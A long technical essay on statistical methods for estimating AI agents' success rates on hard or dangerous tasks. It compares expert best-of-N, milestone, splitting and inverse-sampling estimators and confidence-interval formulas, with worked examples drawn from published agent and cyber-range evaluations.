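Even correct weights can be misleading about uncertainty. Owen describes a simulation to estimate the chance that a software project would run far over schedule, using 10,000 samples from a distribution that made delays more common. One sample carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole set was worth about five equally weighted samples. Yang and colleagues warn that if the altered model rarely produces some natural route to the event, a batch may contain no examples of that route. The weights in the batch then look stable even though the estimate is too low, so an interval calculated from their spread would be too narrow.

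### Why no formula can rescue the bit totals

2⁻ᵇ is the wrong conversion, and plotting bit totals against measured success rates can't produce a better one. As the "hello world" argument by Højmark and colleagues shows, adding trivial steps can give an easy task the same total as a hard one.

Adding one trivial step to a task in the paper's results would give two tasks with about the same score but very different success rates. Agent script scored 0.008, or about 7 bits, and "double then double" scored 0.004, or about 8 bits. If agent script also required the agent to print "hello world", its total would rise to about 8 bits. One of the two tasks would then have a success rate of about 3% and the other 96% (worked calculation).

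They concede that different weights might ease the problem slightly. If a first-place pick had a weight of 0.99 and all later places shared the remaining 0.01, "Double then double" would score 0.99⁸ = 0.92, which is close to the truth. But suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right half the time, so its true success rate is about one in a thousand. In a typical guided run, the expert would go past first place five times, and the score would be at most 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion (worked calculation, for an unsorted list). These weights approximate the unbiased estimator that counts only first-place picks, and both give nearly every run a score that is far too low.

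The argument applies only to formulas that use the total alone. An evaluator who recorded each step could treat trivial steps differently. In the Expert Completion Ratio, a variant in which the expert counts how many of the completions make progress, a step where all of them do has almost no effect on the score.

### Milestone estimates had intervals, and most of them missed

The milestone results come from a biased method that does include an interval. The upper limits in the table are 97.5% limits, calculated by DeepMind's Bayesian method. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out that DeepMind's limit is a one-sided credible bound, which doesn't guarantee any particular coverage at a given true rate, although Højmark and colleagues call the ranges confidence intervals.

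Under strict grading, the interval excluded the measured success rate for one task in ten. Under outcome grading, it excluded the measured rate for seven in ten, and all seven rates were above the upper limit.

Some of these misses may be luck, because the "true" rates come from only 100 runs. The one strict miss is agent script, where a single run succeeded. If the true rate were 0.003, the upper limit, the chance of at least one success in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26%. Three of the outcome misses (marathon pace, Collatz sequence and Secret Santa) could also be luck. For Secret Santa, 48 successes in 100 runs give an exact 95% interval of 38% to 58%, which includes the upper limit of 39.8%. The other four misses are too large to explain this way. The final-answer rate is also above the milestone estimate for all ten tasks. If each rate were equally likely to be above or below its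 estimate, that would happen in one of 1,024 experiments on average (worked calculations).

The two gradings also show where the error comes from. In the scavenger hunt, 79 of 100 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 passed every milestone in order. The other 33 reached the answer another way, which the milestone method treats as impossible. In one maths problem, for example, the milestones were in kilometres per hour, but the agent worked in marathons per hour.

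Starting states are another source of error. On agent script, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor work, and attempts at the second milestone started from that work. When the team used a human-written start instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, which is above the measured rate under either grading. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues caution more generally that an agent's results from prepared states may not match its results from states it reaches by itself. They also cite the 2024 findings on milestones as a reason for caution, but do not test expert best-of-N.

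### More runs narrow the interval and leave the bias

An estimate's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. More runs reduce only the variance.

The milestone method can greatly reduce variance. Højmark and colleagues prove that, when its assumptions hold, its variance is no higher than that of the same number of end-to-end runs. If an agent passes each of two milestones one time in 20, 100 attempts at each give a variance of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ten times lower than the 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ from 100 end-to-end runs (worked calculation).

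When the assumptions fail, collecting more data can narrow the interval until it excludes the real success rate. For the debugging task, the milestone estimate was 0.364 with an upper limit of 0.452, so the interval included the measured rate of 0.40. A hundred times as many attempts would shrink the margin to about a tenth of its size. If the estimate stayed the same, the upper limit would fall to about 0.373, and the interval would exclude 0.40 (worked calculation).

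For expert best-of-N, the extreme case is again "double then double". The score suggests that the expert picked the top completion at all eight steps in all three guided runs. If so, each run scored 1/256, and a bootstrap that resampled those scores would return an interval from 0.0039 to 0.0039, while the true rate would be near 0.96.

Weighted ensemble sampling, one of the alternatives that Højmark and colleagues suggested, can go wrong in the opposite way. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it from physics:

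1. The software starts many answers from one prompt and gives them equal weights that add up to one.
2. At set points it pauses and sorts the unfinished answers into groups according to how likely they seem to lead to the rare event.
3. It copies answers in thinly populated groups and drops some in crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same.
4. At the end it adds up the weights of the answers in which the event occurred.

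Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, but bad groups make it useless in practice. In a test on toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, random grouping gave an estimate of exactly zero in 91% of repetitions, compared with 3% for one of their better groupings. More repetitions would eventually correct the estimate from random grouping, because its errors average out, but they wouldn't correct the errors in expert bits, which don't average out.

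An expert could in principle also help by sorting an agent's half-finished runs by how promising they look. The grouping can't bias the result, so poor judgement would only make the estimate less precise. The experiments by Liu and colleagues cover only single written answers, and applying the method to an agent's runs would also require the evaluator to save and copy the state of the computer at each pause.

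### What guided runs are still good for

Højmark and colleagues say expert best-of-N has two advantages over milestones. It works on tasks that can't be divided into a fixed sequence, such as fixing several unrelated bugs in any order, and it can bring out behaviour that an unaided agent almost never shows. However, it requires an expert's time at every step.

A successful guided run is also informative even without a score. The model writes every message and the expert only chooses which to use, so the run shows that the model can produce each part of a complete solution within 16 tries, given the right path up to that point. For a dangerous task, that may be reason enough to investigate further.

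The scores may still rank models on the same task, even though they failed to rank different tasks. Each step adds at least one bit, so if two models take the same number of steps, their totals differ only because of picks below first place. But if the number of steps differs, the ranking can be misleading. A model that finishes in twelve small steps, all first-place picks, gets 12 bits. Another that finishes in six steps but needs third-place picks at two of them gets 4 + 2 × 3.58 = 11.2 bits, so it ranks as more capable although it needed more help (worked calculation). Sorting can also reverse the order, as when the common command is the useless one.

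The best evidence so far that the scores can rank models is in the Gemma 2 report, where bits and milestones put three models in the same order. This is weak support, because two unrelated orderings of three models would match one time in six by chance.

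## What must be recorded in a guided run for an interval to exist?

The evaluator must record counts that have a known sampling distribution and continue each run by a rule that doesn't distort the later steps. Expert best-of-N does neither. The evaluator could fix this by counting the acceptable completions, continuing from a random one of them, drawing more completions until enough have passed, and following up some of the rejects. No published guided trial appears to combine all four changes.

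### Counting the acceptable completions

The simplest change is to have the expert judge every completion at a step instead of stopping at the first good one. The team behind the ten-task comparison proposed this in 2024 under the name Expert Completion Ratio. Each step goes like this:

1. The software samples N completions (ten in the team's test) and keeps the duplicates.
2. The expert counts how many of them make progress. The team sorted the list to make grading easier, but the order doesn't affect the score.
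3. The expert picks the best completion, and the run continues from it.

After the run, the evaluator treats each step as a milestone with its own pass rate. The evaluator then uses DeepMind's Bayesian method for milestones to turn the counts into an average and an upper limit for the whole task.

If one completion makes progress with probability a, and the software draws N of them independently from the same state, the number that make progress follows the binomial distribution, as passes at a milestone do. This holds only if duplicates are kept. At the step where the model writes one good command 30% of the time and never repeats a useless one, 16 completions would contain about 4.8 copies of the good command and 11.2 useless commands, which gives the correct share of 30%. If duplicates are removed, only about 1 in 12 would be good, or 8% (worked calculation).

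The Bayesian method also needs a prior belief about each step. The team used a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/50. After A acceptable completions out of ten, the average of the updated belief is therefore (A + 0.02)/10.04. They wanted the prior to have little influence but to leave a slight chance of failure at steps where all ten completions made progress. At such a step the average is 10.02/10.04, or 0.998. Eight such steps in a row give 0.998⁸ = 0.984, which matches the score the team reported for "double then double". A uniform prior, which adds 1 to each count, would have given (11/12)⁸, or 0.50, for the same eight steps (worked calculations).

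The small prior gives sensible averages but poor intervals. After ten passes in ten attempts, it puts more than 99% of the probability on pass rates above 90%. Yet an agent that passes only 80% of the time would get ten out of ten in about 11% of batches (calculated as 0.8¹⁰).

| Task | Success rate, final answer only | Success rate, strict | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
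| Marathon pace | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.082 |
| Fibonacci square | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.366 |
| Debugging program | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.298 |
| Secret Santa | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.364 |
| Collatz sequence | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.648 |
| Scavenger hunt | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.367 |
| Freon volume | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.239 |
| Food sales | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.696 |
| Double then double | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.984 |

These scores are far better than expert best-of-N. Their rank correlation with the final-answer success rates is 0.77, compared with 0.06 for expert best-of-N and 0.95 for milestones (calculated from the table). Eight of the ten are still too low, by factors of 1.2 to 3.8. The scores are closer to the strict rates (average gap 0.08) than to the final-answer rates (0.20). Each score averages three runs, and an unfinished run counts as zero, so one failure can lower a score substantially. The team published averages without upper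 limits, so the coverage of the method's intervals is untested. Højmark and colleagues left the method out of their later workshop paper and recommended rare-event sampling instead.

The team named two questionable assumptions in its method. If 3 of 10 completions make progress, the method assumes the other 7 would never have led to success. This is hard to check, and it becomes less plausible as models get better at correcting their own errors. The method also assumes all acceptable completions are equally good starting points for the rest of the task. But the expert continues from the best one, so the counts at later steps come from an unusually promising path.

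### Continuing from a random acceptable completion

Suppose half of all completions at a step are acceptable, and the acceptable ones are of two equally common kinds. The agent finishes the task 80% of the time after the better kind and 20% of the time after the worse kind. Rejected completions never lead to success. An unaided agent writes each acceptable kind a quarter of the time, so its true success rate is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25.

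If the expert always continues from the better kind of acceptable completion, the acceptable share is 0.5 and the later success rate is 0.8, so their product is 0.4. (With ten completions, the exact average is 0.39 because about 6% of batches contain none of the better kind.) If the software instead picks an acceptable completion at random, the later success rate averages 0.5, and the product is 0.25, which is correct (worked calculation).

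This works for any number of steps. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the numbers of acceptable completions out of N at each step, and let F be 1 if the run ends in success and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from one run is

(A₁/N) × (A₂/N) × … × (Aₖ/N) × F.

A step with no acceptable completion ends the run with an estimate of zero. On average, the estimate equals the probability that an unaided agent would write an acceptable completion at every step and succeed. The proof is a worked calculation:

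- From any state, let v be the unaided agent's chance of writing only acceptable completions from there on and finishing the task. For a completion c, let g(c) be the same chance once the agent has used c, or zero if c is unacceptable. An unaided agent uses one random completion, so v is the average of g(c).
- The software draws N completions, of which A are acceptable, and picks one of those A at random. The average of g for the pick is the sum of g over the acceptable completions, divided by A.
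- Multiplying by A/N cancels the A. That leaves the sum of g over all N completions divided by N, since the unacceptable ones add nothing. This is a plain average over N random completions, so across many batches it averages v.
- The argument applies to the last step, then to the one before it, and so on back to the start of the task.

The same cancellation appears in sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that drop and copy partial samples before they are complete. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) uses it to show that an estimate stays unbiased when the software randomly resamples unfinished texts.

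If the expert accepts every completion, every factor is 1 and the estimate is F, the result of an unaided run. A successful run with ten approved steps therefore scores 1, not 1/1,024.

The estimate is also never too high on average, whatever standard the expert applies. A strict or inconsistent expert discards some completions that might have led to success, which can only lower the sum in the proof. Two experts with different standards will get different averages, but both will be at or below the agent's end-to-end success rate. A lower confidence limit from such runs is therefore valid for that rate, but an upper limit isn't valid until someone has examined the rejected completions.

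Random choice keeps most of the statistical benefit of guidance. Suppose a task has ten steps, half of the completions at each step are acceptable, and a run succeeds if it gets through all ten. The true rate is 1/1,024, and one unaided run has a variance of 1,023 times the square of that rate. For a guided run with ten completions per step, the average of (A/N)² is 0.275, which is 1.1 times the square of 0.5, so the variance is 1.1¹⁰ − 1 = 1.6 times the square of the rate. One guided run therefore gives about as precise an estimate as 640 unaided runs (worked calculation), although the expert must give 100 verdicts.

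An acceptable completion can still lead to a dead end. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) describes a model that must write a sentence using only words of five letters or fewer. The model can pass the check at every step and still reach "30-yr fixed mortg", which it has no good way to continue. Likewise, an expert may approve a sensible-looking command that breaks something the agent needs ten steps later. The factor F accounts for this as long as the failed run stays in the data.

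### Multilevel splitting and saved states

A guided run with random choice is a thin version of multilevel splitting, an established way to estimate the probability of rare events. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 and place DeepMind's milestone method in the same tradition. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use it to estimate how often a wireless network fails to recover from a disruption:

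1. The software starts M simulations and runs each until it reaches the next level of degradation or time runs out.
2. It saves the state of every simulation that reached the level.
3. It draws from the saved states at random, with replacement, until it has M simulations again, and continues each one with fresh randomness.
4. At the end it multiplies the shares that got through at each level.

The product is unbiased if the samples are independent. In a guided run, the N completions correspond to the M simulations, and the expert decides which ones get through. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes splitting as sequential Monte Carlo with a yes-or-no test instead of the smooth score used in other versions, and an expert's verdict is also a yes-or-no test.

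Unlike a population of partial runs, a guided run keeps only one survivor. In the example with two kinds of acceptable completion, a guided run follows one kind and provides no information about the other. A population of ten partial runs would usually include both. The expert would give the same number of verdicts, but would have to keep track of ten different situations at once.

According to López and Azarbahram, splitting requires software that can pause a simulation and resume it from the saved state, and each resumed copy must continue with its own randomness. A guided run that follows a single path needs no saved states, because the N completions are only text until the software executes the chosen one. Saved states become necessary if the evaluator keeps several partial runs going, or if the expert can't judge a command without seeing what it does. An evaluator can copy a virtual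 machine, but not a website where the agent has opened an account or an email it has sent.

In simulated environments, copying partial agent runs is practical. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran several copies of an agent in parallel on online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game. At chosen steps, their software dropped unpromising runs and copied promising ones. A small model trained on the agent's earlier attempts, rather than a human expert, judged which runs were promising. They aimed to improve performance and didn't estimate success rates, so the work shows only that copying and dropping runs is feasible.

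Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also used splitting, applying an adaptive version to the internal activations of small language models for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They note that only the idealised method is guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate. Their version samples from a fitted approximation of the activations, so any mismatch between the two can bias the estimate. Copying an agent's runs avoids this particular problem because the agent itself produces every continuation.

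### Drawing until enough completions pass

Sampling a fixed number of completions, N, at every step wastes the expert's time on easy steps and often yields no acceptable completion on hard ones. If one completion in 20 is acceptable, a batch of ten contains none about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), which ends the run.

The alternative is inverse sampling, in which the expert reads an unsorted list until they have found r acceptable completions, and records the number read, n. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proves that the estimate (r − 1)/(n − 1) is unbiased and gives its approximate variance as r(n − r)/(n²(n − 1)). As a worked example, if the third acceptable completion is the ninth one read, the estimate is 0.25, the variance is 3 × 6/(81 × 8) = 0.028, and the standard error is about 0.17.

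Lipkin and colleagues use this estimator to make language models obey a rule, such as the grammar of a database query. Their software draws tokens until the required number have passed, then continues from the first one that passed. That token is a fair random choice among the acceptable ones, and its identity is unrelated to how many draws the software needed, so the product of the step estimates stays unbiased. They found that two acceptances per step worked well. A program judged the tokens in their tests, so extra draws took little effort, but they would take more if an expert had to read an agent's messages.

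The subtraction of 1 is easy to leave out, but omitting it causes a large error over many steps. López and Azarbahram show that when attempts stop at a target of r acceptances, dividing acceptances by attempts overestimates the true share, a, by a fraction of about (1 − a)/r. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, calls this bias minor and controllable with large targets, but with an expert the targets are small. If half of all completions are acceptable and r is 3, the plain ratio is about 16% too high on average. Over ten such steps, the product is too high by a factor of 1.16¹⁰, or about 4.4 (worked calculation).

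With r = 3, the standard error of Haldane's estimate never exceeds the true share of acceptable completions, however small that share is. With a fixed sample of 16 completions and a true share of one in a thousand, the standard error is about eight times the share (worked calculations). However, Haldane's method makes it impossible to know in advance how many completions must be read.

Duplicates must count towards n, but the expert doesn't have to read them again, because the software can reuse the verdict on an identical text. Lipkin and colleagues also have a version that never draws the same rejected item twice. It keeps drawing until two items have passed and estimates the acceptable share as (1 − ψ)/(m + 1). Here m is the number of different rejected items, and ψ is the total probability of those that came up before the first acceptance. Suppose a model writes one useless command 70%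 of the time and something acceptable otherwise. The worked calculation has three cases:

- The useless command comes up first (70%), so ψ is 0.7 and m is 1. The estimate is 0.3/2 = 0.15.
- It comes up after the first acceptance (0.3 × 0.7 = 21%), so ψ is 0 and m is 1. The estimate is 1/2.
- It never comes up (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), and the estimate is 1.

The average is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.30, as it should be. To use this formula, the evaluator needs the probability the model assigns to each whole message.

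### Following up the rejects

The estimates so far leave out every success that passes through a completion the expert rejected. To find out how much is missing, the evaluator can pick some rejected completions at random, restore the state in which the model wrote each one, and let the agent continue from that completion without help.

If 20 such continuations all fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate after a reject is about 14%. At a true rate of 13.9%, all 20 would fail with probability 0.861²⁰, or 5%.

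If half of the completions at a step are rejects, and up to 14% of rejects could still lead to success, they could add 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 to the success rate, raising an estimate of 0.25 to 0.32. At a step where only 5% of completions are acceptable, the rejects could add 0.95 × 0.14 = 0.13, more than the 0.05 that the acceptable ones would contribute if they all led to success. Lowering the limit on the rejects to 1% would take about 300 failed continuations in a row (worked calculations). Guided runs can therefore show with little effort that an agent has at least some chance of success, but showing that it has almost none still takes many unaided continuations.

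If the evaluator continues one randomly chosen reject at every step, the results also give an unbiased estimate of the end-to-end success rate. Every successful run that includes an unacceptable completion has a first one, at some step j. For each step j, the evaluator multiplies the acceptable shares of all earlier steps by the rejected share at step j, then by 1 if the continued reject succeeded or 0 if it failed. The evaluator then adds these terms to the original estimate to get the end-to-end estimate. The proof uses the same cancellation as before, with rejects in place of acceptable completions (worked calculation).

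An evaluator with a limited budget should follow up more rejects early in the task than late, because a success after an early reject carries more weight. If half of the completions are acceptable at every step, a success after a reject adds 0.5 at the first step, 0.25 at the second and 0.125 at the third.

Another option is to let the guided run occasionally continue from a reject. According to *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), the final estimate is unbiased whatever intermediate targets guide the sampling, as long as the final target is correct. Suppose five of ten completions are acceptable, and the software is ten times as likely to pick a given acceptable completion as a given reject. It continues from an acceptable completion in 5/5.5, or 91%, of cases and multiplies the estimate by 0.55. In the other 9%, it continues from a reject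 and multiplies the estimate by 5.5 (worked calculation). This keeps every route to success open, but a few runs with large factors can dominate the average.

### Fixing the number of runs and keeping the failures

All of these guarantees fail if the evaluator decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose that guided runs succeed 30% of the time, and that the evaluator repeats them until one succeeds, then estimates the success rate as one divided by the number of runs. The average estimate is (0.3/0.7) × ln(1/0.3), or 52%. Reporting only the run that worked is worse, since it implies a success rate of 100% (worked calculation). Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that an evaluator who chooses the counts or the acceptance rule after seeing the data must calibrate the whole procedure separately. The evaluator should fix the number of runs, the value of N or r, and a written standard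 for "acceptable" before the first run.

Failed runs must be included in the average as zeros. If three runs give 0.02, 0 and 0, the estimate is 0.0067, not 0.02. López and Azarbahram apply the same rule when a simulation never reaches the next level or the budget runs out first. An expert who gives up on a step after reading 200 useless completions has also run out of budget. The guided runs also need the same message limit as the unaided agent, because with a looser limit the estimate would include successes that the agent could never reach alone. Højmark and colleagues stopped their unaided runs after 30 messages.

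### What each change costs the expert

Expert best-of-N already has the expert reading at every step. Counting adds to this reading, mostly at easy steps. The worked calculations in this table assume an unsorted list:

| Procedure | Completions read per step if 99% are acceptable | If 50% are | If 5% are | Chance of finding none if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first acceptable one of 16 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 44% |
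| Count among 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60% |
| Count among 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 44% |
| Draw until 2 pass | 2.0 | 4.0 | 40 | 0% |
| Draw until 3 pass | 3.0 | 6.0 | 60 | 0% |

Suppose a task has 18 steps where 99% of completions are acceptable and two where 5% are. Counting the acceptable completions among ten at each step takes 200 verdicts for a full run, but only 16% of runs get past both hard steps. Drawing completions at each step until three are acceptable takes about 175 verdicts on average, and no run ends for lack of an acceptable completion. At one minute per verdict, that is almost three hours per run (worked calculation).

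Random choice requires no extra reading, and the expert doesn't have to compare the good completions to find the best. But it makes more guided runs fail. In the example with two kinds of acceptable completion, about 50% of runs succeed with random choice, versus 77% when the expert picks the better kind (worked calculation, with ten completions). Following up rejects requires computing time and saved states, but almost no expert time if a program can check the final answer.

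## How is an interval computed from three to ten attempts?

When every attempt either succeeds or fails, the only data needed to compute an interval are the number of attempts, n, and the number of successes, k. The same calculation applies to three unaided runs, ten attempts at a milestone, or ten completions that an expert has judged at one step, as long as the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. With so few attempts, the choice of formula matters a lot. For 3 successes in 3 attempts, the four formulas below give lower limits of 0.29, 0.40, 0.44 and 1.

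### Why the normal interval fails

The textbook formula treats the observed share of successes, p̂ = k/n, as if it were normally distributed around the true rate. The 95% interval, also called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 3 of 10, this formula gives 0.02 to 0.58, which looks reasonable. For 1 of 10, it gives −0.09 to 0.29, which includes impossible negative values. For 3 of 3, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1, which would mean that the agent never fails. But an agent that succeeds half the time gets 3 of 3 in one batch out of eight. The interval also shrinks to a point at 0 of n.

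With three attempts, a nominal 95% interval of this kind contains the true rate only about half the time, if all true rates are equally likely (worked calculation):

- Zero, one, two and three successes then each occur in 25% of batches.
- After zero or three successes the interval has no width and misses.
- After one success it runs from −0.20 to 0.87, and after two from 0.13 to 1.20. Each contains the true rate about 99% of the time.
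- Coverage is therefore 0.5 × 0.99, or about 50%.

### Three better formulas

The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error at each candidate rate p instead of at p̂. It keeps every p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

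For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or 0.11 to 0.60. When every attempt succeeds, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), so for 3 of 3 the lower limit is 3/6.84 = 0.44. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend this interval for agents that operate phone and computer interfaces, with as few as three runs.

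The Clopper–Pearson interval is the exact method that gave 2.5% to 55.6% for 2 successes in 10. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit the rate at which k or fewer would. These are worked calculations:

- For 3 of 3, the lower limit solves p³ = 0.025, which gives 0.29. The upper limit is 1.
- For 3 of 10, the lower limit is 0.067. At that rate, the chances of zero, one and two successes are 0.501, 0.358 and 0.115, which leaves 2.5% for three or more.
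- The upper limit for 3 of 10 is 0.65 (more exactly 0.6525). At that rate, the chances of zero, one, two and three successes add up to 0.00003 + 0.0005 + 0.0041 + 0.0204, or 2.5%.

The third option is a credible interval. With a uniform prior, it is the middle 95% of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. For 3 of 10, that is Beta(4, 8), which gives 0.11 to 0.61. For 3 of 3, it is Beta(4, 1), where the probability of a rate below x is x⁴, so the limits are 0.025^(1/4) = 0.40 and 0.975^(1/4) = 0.994. This interval excludes a success rate of 1. An evaluator can include it by cutting off 5% at the bottom and nothing at the top, which gives 0.47 to 1 (worked calculations).

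The limits of the Clopper–Pearson interval are also quantiles of beta distributions, according to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the normal interval). The lower limit comes from Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit from Beta(k + 1, n − k). Each of these distributions has one parameter that is 1 smaller than in the credible interval's distribution, which moves the lower limit down and the upper limit up.

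All of these intervals depend only on k and n, so an evaluator can look them up. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on training robots, prints the Wilson interval for every possible count out of ten. The other figures below are worked calculations:

| Successes | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Credible (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 to 1 | 0.44 to 1 | 0.29 to 1 | 0.40 to 0.994 |
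| 1 of 10 | −0.09 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.003 to 0.45 | 0.02 to 0.41 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.11 to 0.60 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| 12 of 12 | 1 to 1 | 0.76 to 1 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.998 |

### Ten attempts at a cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

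AISI published these counts without intervals. The Wilson interval for 6 of 10 is 0.31 to 0.83, so the model might complete the attack anywhere from about one time in three to five times in six. This uncertainty doesn't weaken AISI's main conclusion, because one success is enough to show that a model can complete a range. But the counts are weak evidence about which model is better. If both models had the same success rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would get six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time (worked calculation).

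Bowyer and colleagues recommend another way to compare two models, by calculating the probability that one has the higher rate. With uniform priors, the posterior distributions for the two models' rates are Beta(7, 5) and Beta(4, 8), and the probability that Mythos Preview's rate is higher is about 90% (worked calculation).

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose the simpler rule of not declaring a winner when the credible intervals overlap. This rule can leave a comparison undecided even when one model very probably has the higher success rate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones ten times and recorded one success. The credible intervals for Mythos Preview's 6 of 10 and Kimi K3's 1 of 10 overlap between 0.31 and 0.41, but the probability that Mythos Preview has the higher rate is about 99%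 (worked calculation, which assumes that the two institutes' test conditions were equivalent).

More recent models have reached a 100% success rate, where the normal interval has zero width. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on a harder range with stronger security controls. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that GPT-6.2 succeeded in twelve of twelve attempts. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit for that result is 0.74, so it is still compatible with a model that fails one attempt in four.

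An interval for completed runs doesn't measure how often runs finish. If two more runs had stopped early and the evaluator had counted them as failures, the record would be 12 of 14 and the Wilson interval would be 0.60 to 0.96 (worked calculation).

An evaluator could try to narrow an interval by using earlier results as the prior, which Hariri and colleagues suggest for closely related models. But when capabilities jump between versions, this pulls the estimate toward the old version's success rate, as Zero Energy illustrates. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed ten times and an evaluator used those failures as prior data for GPT-6.2, the updated belief after twelve successes would be Beta(13, 11), with an average of 54%, even though GPT-6.2 had not failed once (worked calculation).

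### What simulations show about coverage

Bowyer and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 attempts), for a total of 80,000 sets. They then measured the coverage of each kind of interval, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

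The normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage on small sets. Even with 100 attempts, the normal 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and credible intervals came close to the stated coverage at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or credible intervals.

The design favours the credible interval, though. When the true rates come from the same distribution as the prior, a 95% credible interval is guaranteed to have exactly 95% coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tested a mismatch, drawing rates that clustered around 17%, 50% or 83% while keeping the uniform prior. The credible intervals were then too wide on small sets, a fairly harmless error. Rates close to zero, which matter most for dangerous capabilities, can instead make the intervals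 too narrow.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured the worst case as well as the average. The simulations covered twelve success rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size:

| 95% interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Coverage with 15 items | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 0.18 |
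| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% | 0.18 |
| Credible (uniform prior) | 94.9% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 0.21 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 0.21 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 0.23 |

The credible interval's lowest coverage, 81%, is about what ten items would give at a true success rate of 2%. With one success in ten, the interval starts at 2.3%, above the true rate. It therefore covers the true rate only when there are no successes, which happens in 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of batches of ten (worked calculation).

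Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results and warns against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. But the paper's breakdown by sample size starts at 15 items, and evalstats, the accompanying software, reports no statistics for fewer than 15. For three attempts, coverage averaged over all true pass rates is about 96% for Wilson, 99% for Clopper–Pearson and 50% for the normal interval (worked calculation).

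### Guaranteed coverage or good average coverage

The simulations do not settle whether a 95% interval should have at least 95% coverage at every true rate or about 95% coverage on average across rates. Clopper–Pearson guarantees the first, and its coverage is usually above 95%. Wilson achieves the second, with coverage above 95% at some rates and below it at others. D'Oro and colleagues describe Wilson's coverage as near the stated level even for three runs and rates near 0 or 1, but that claim is too strong for individual rates.

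Suppose the true rate is 1.7% and an evaluator makes ten attempts. At least one attempt succeeds in 16% of such batches (1 − 0.983¹⁰). The Wilson interval after one success starts at 1.8%, so it misses the true rate in all of those batches, and coverage is only 84%. The Clopper–Pearson interval after one success starts at 0.25%. It misses only after two or more successes, so its coverage is 98.8% (worked calculation). Arawjo's table doesn't show this dip because the lowest rate tested was 2%, just above the Wilson interval's lower limit of 1.8%.

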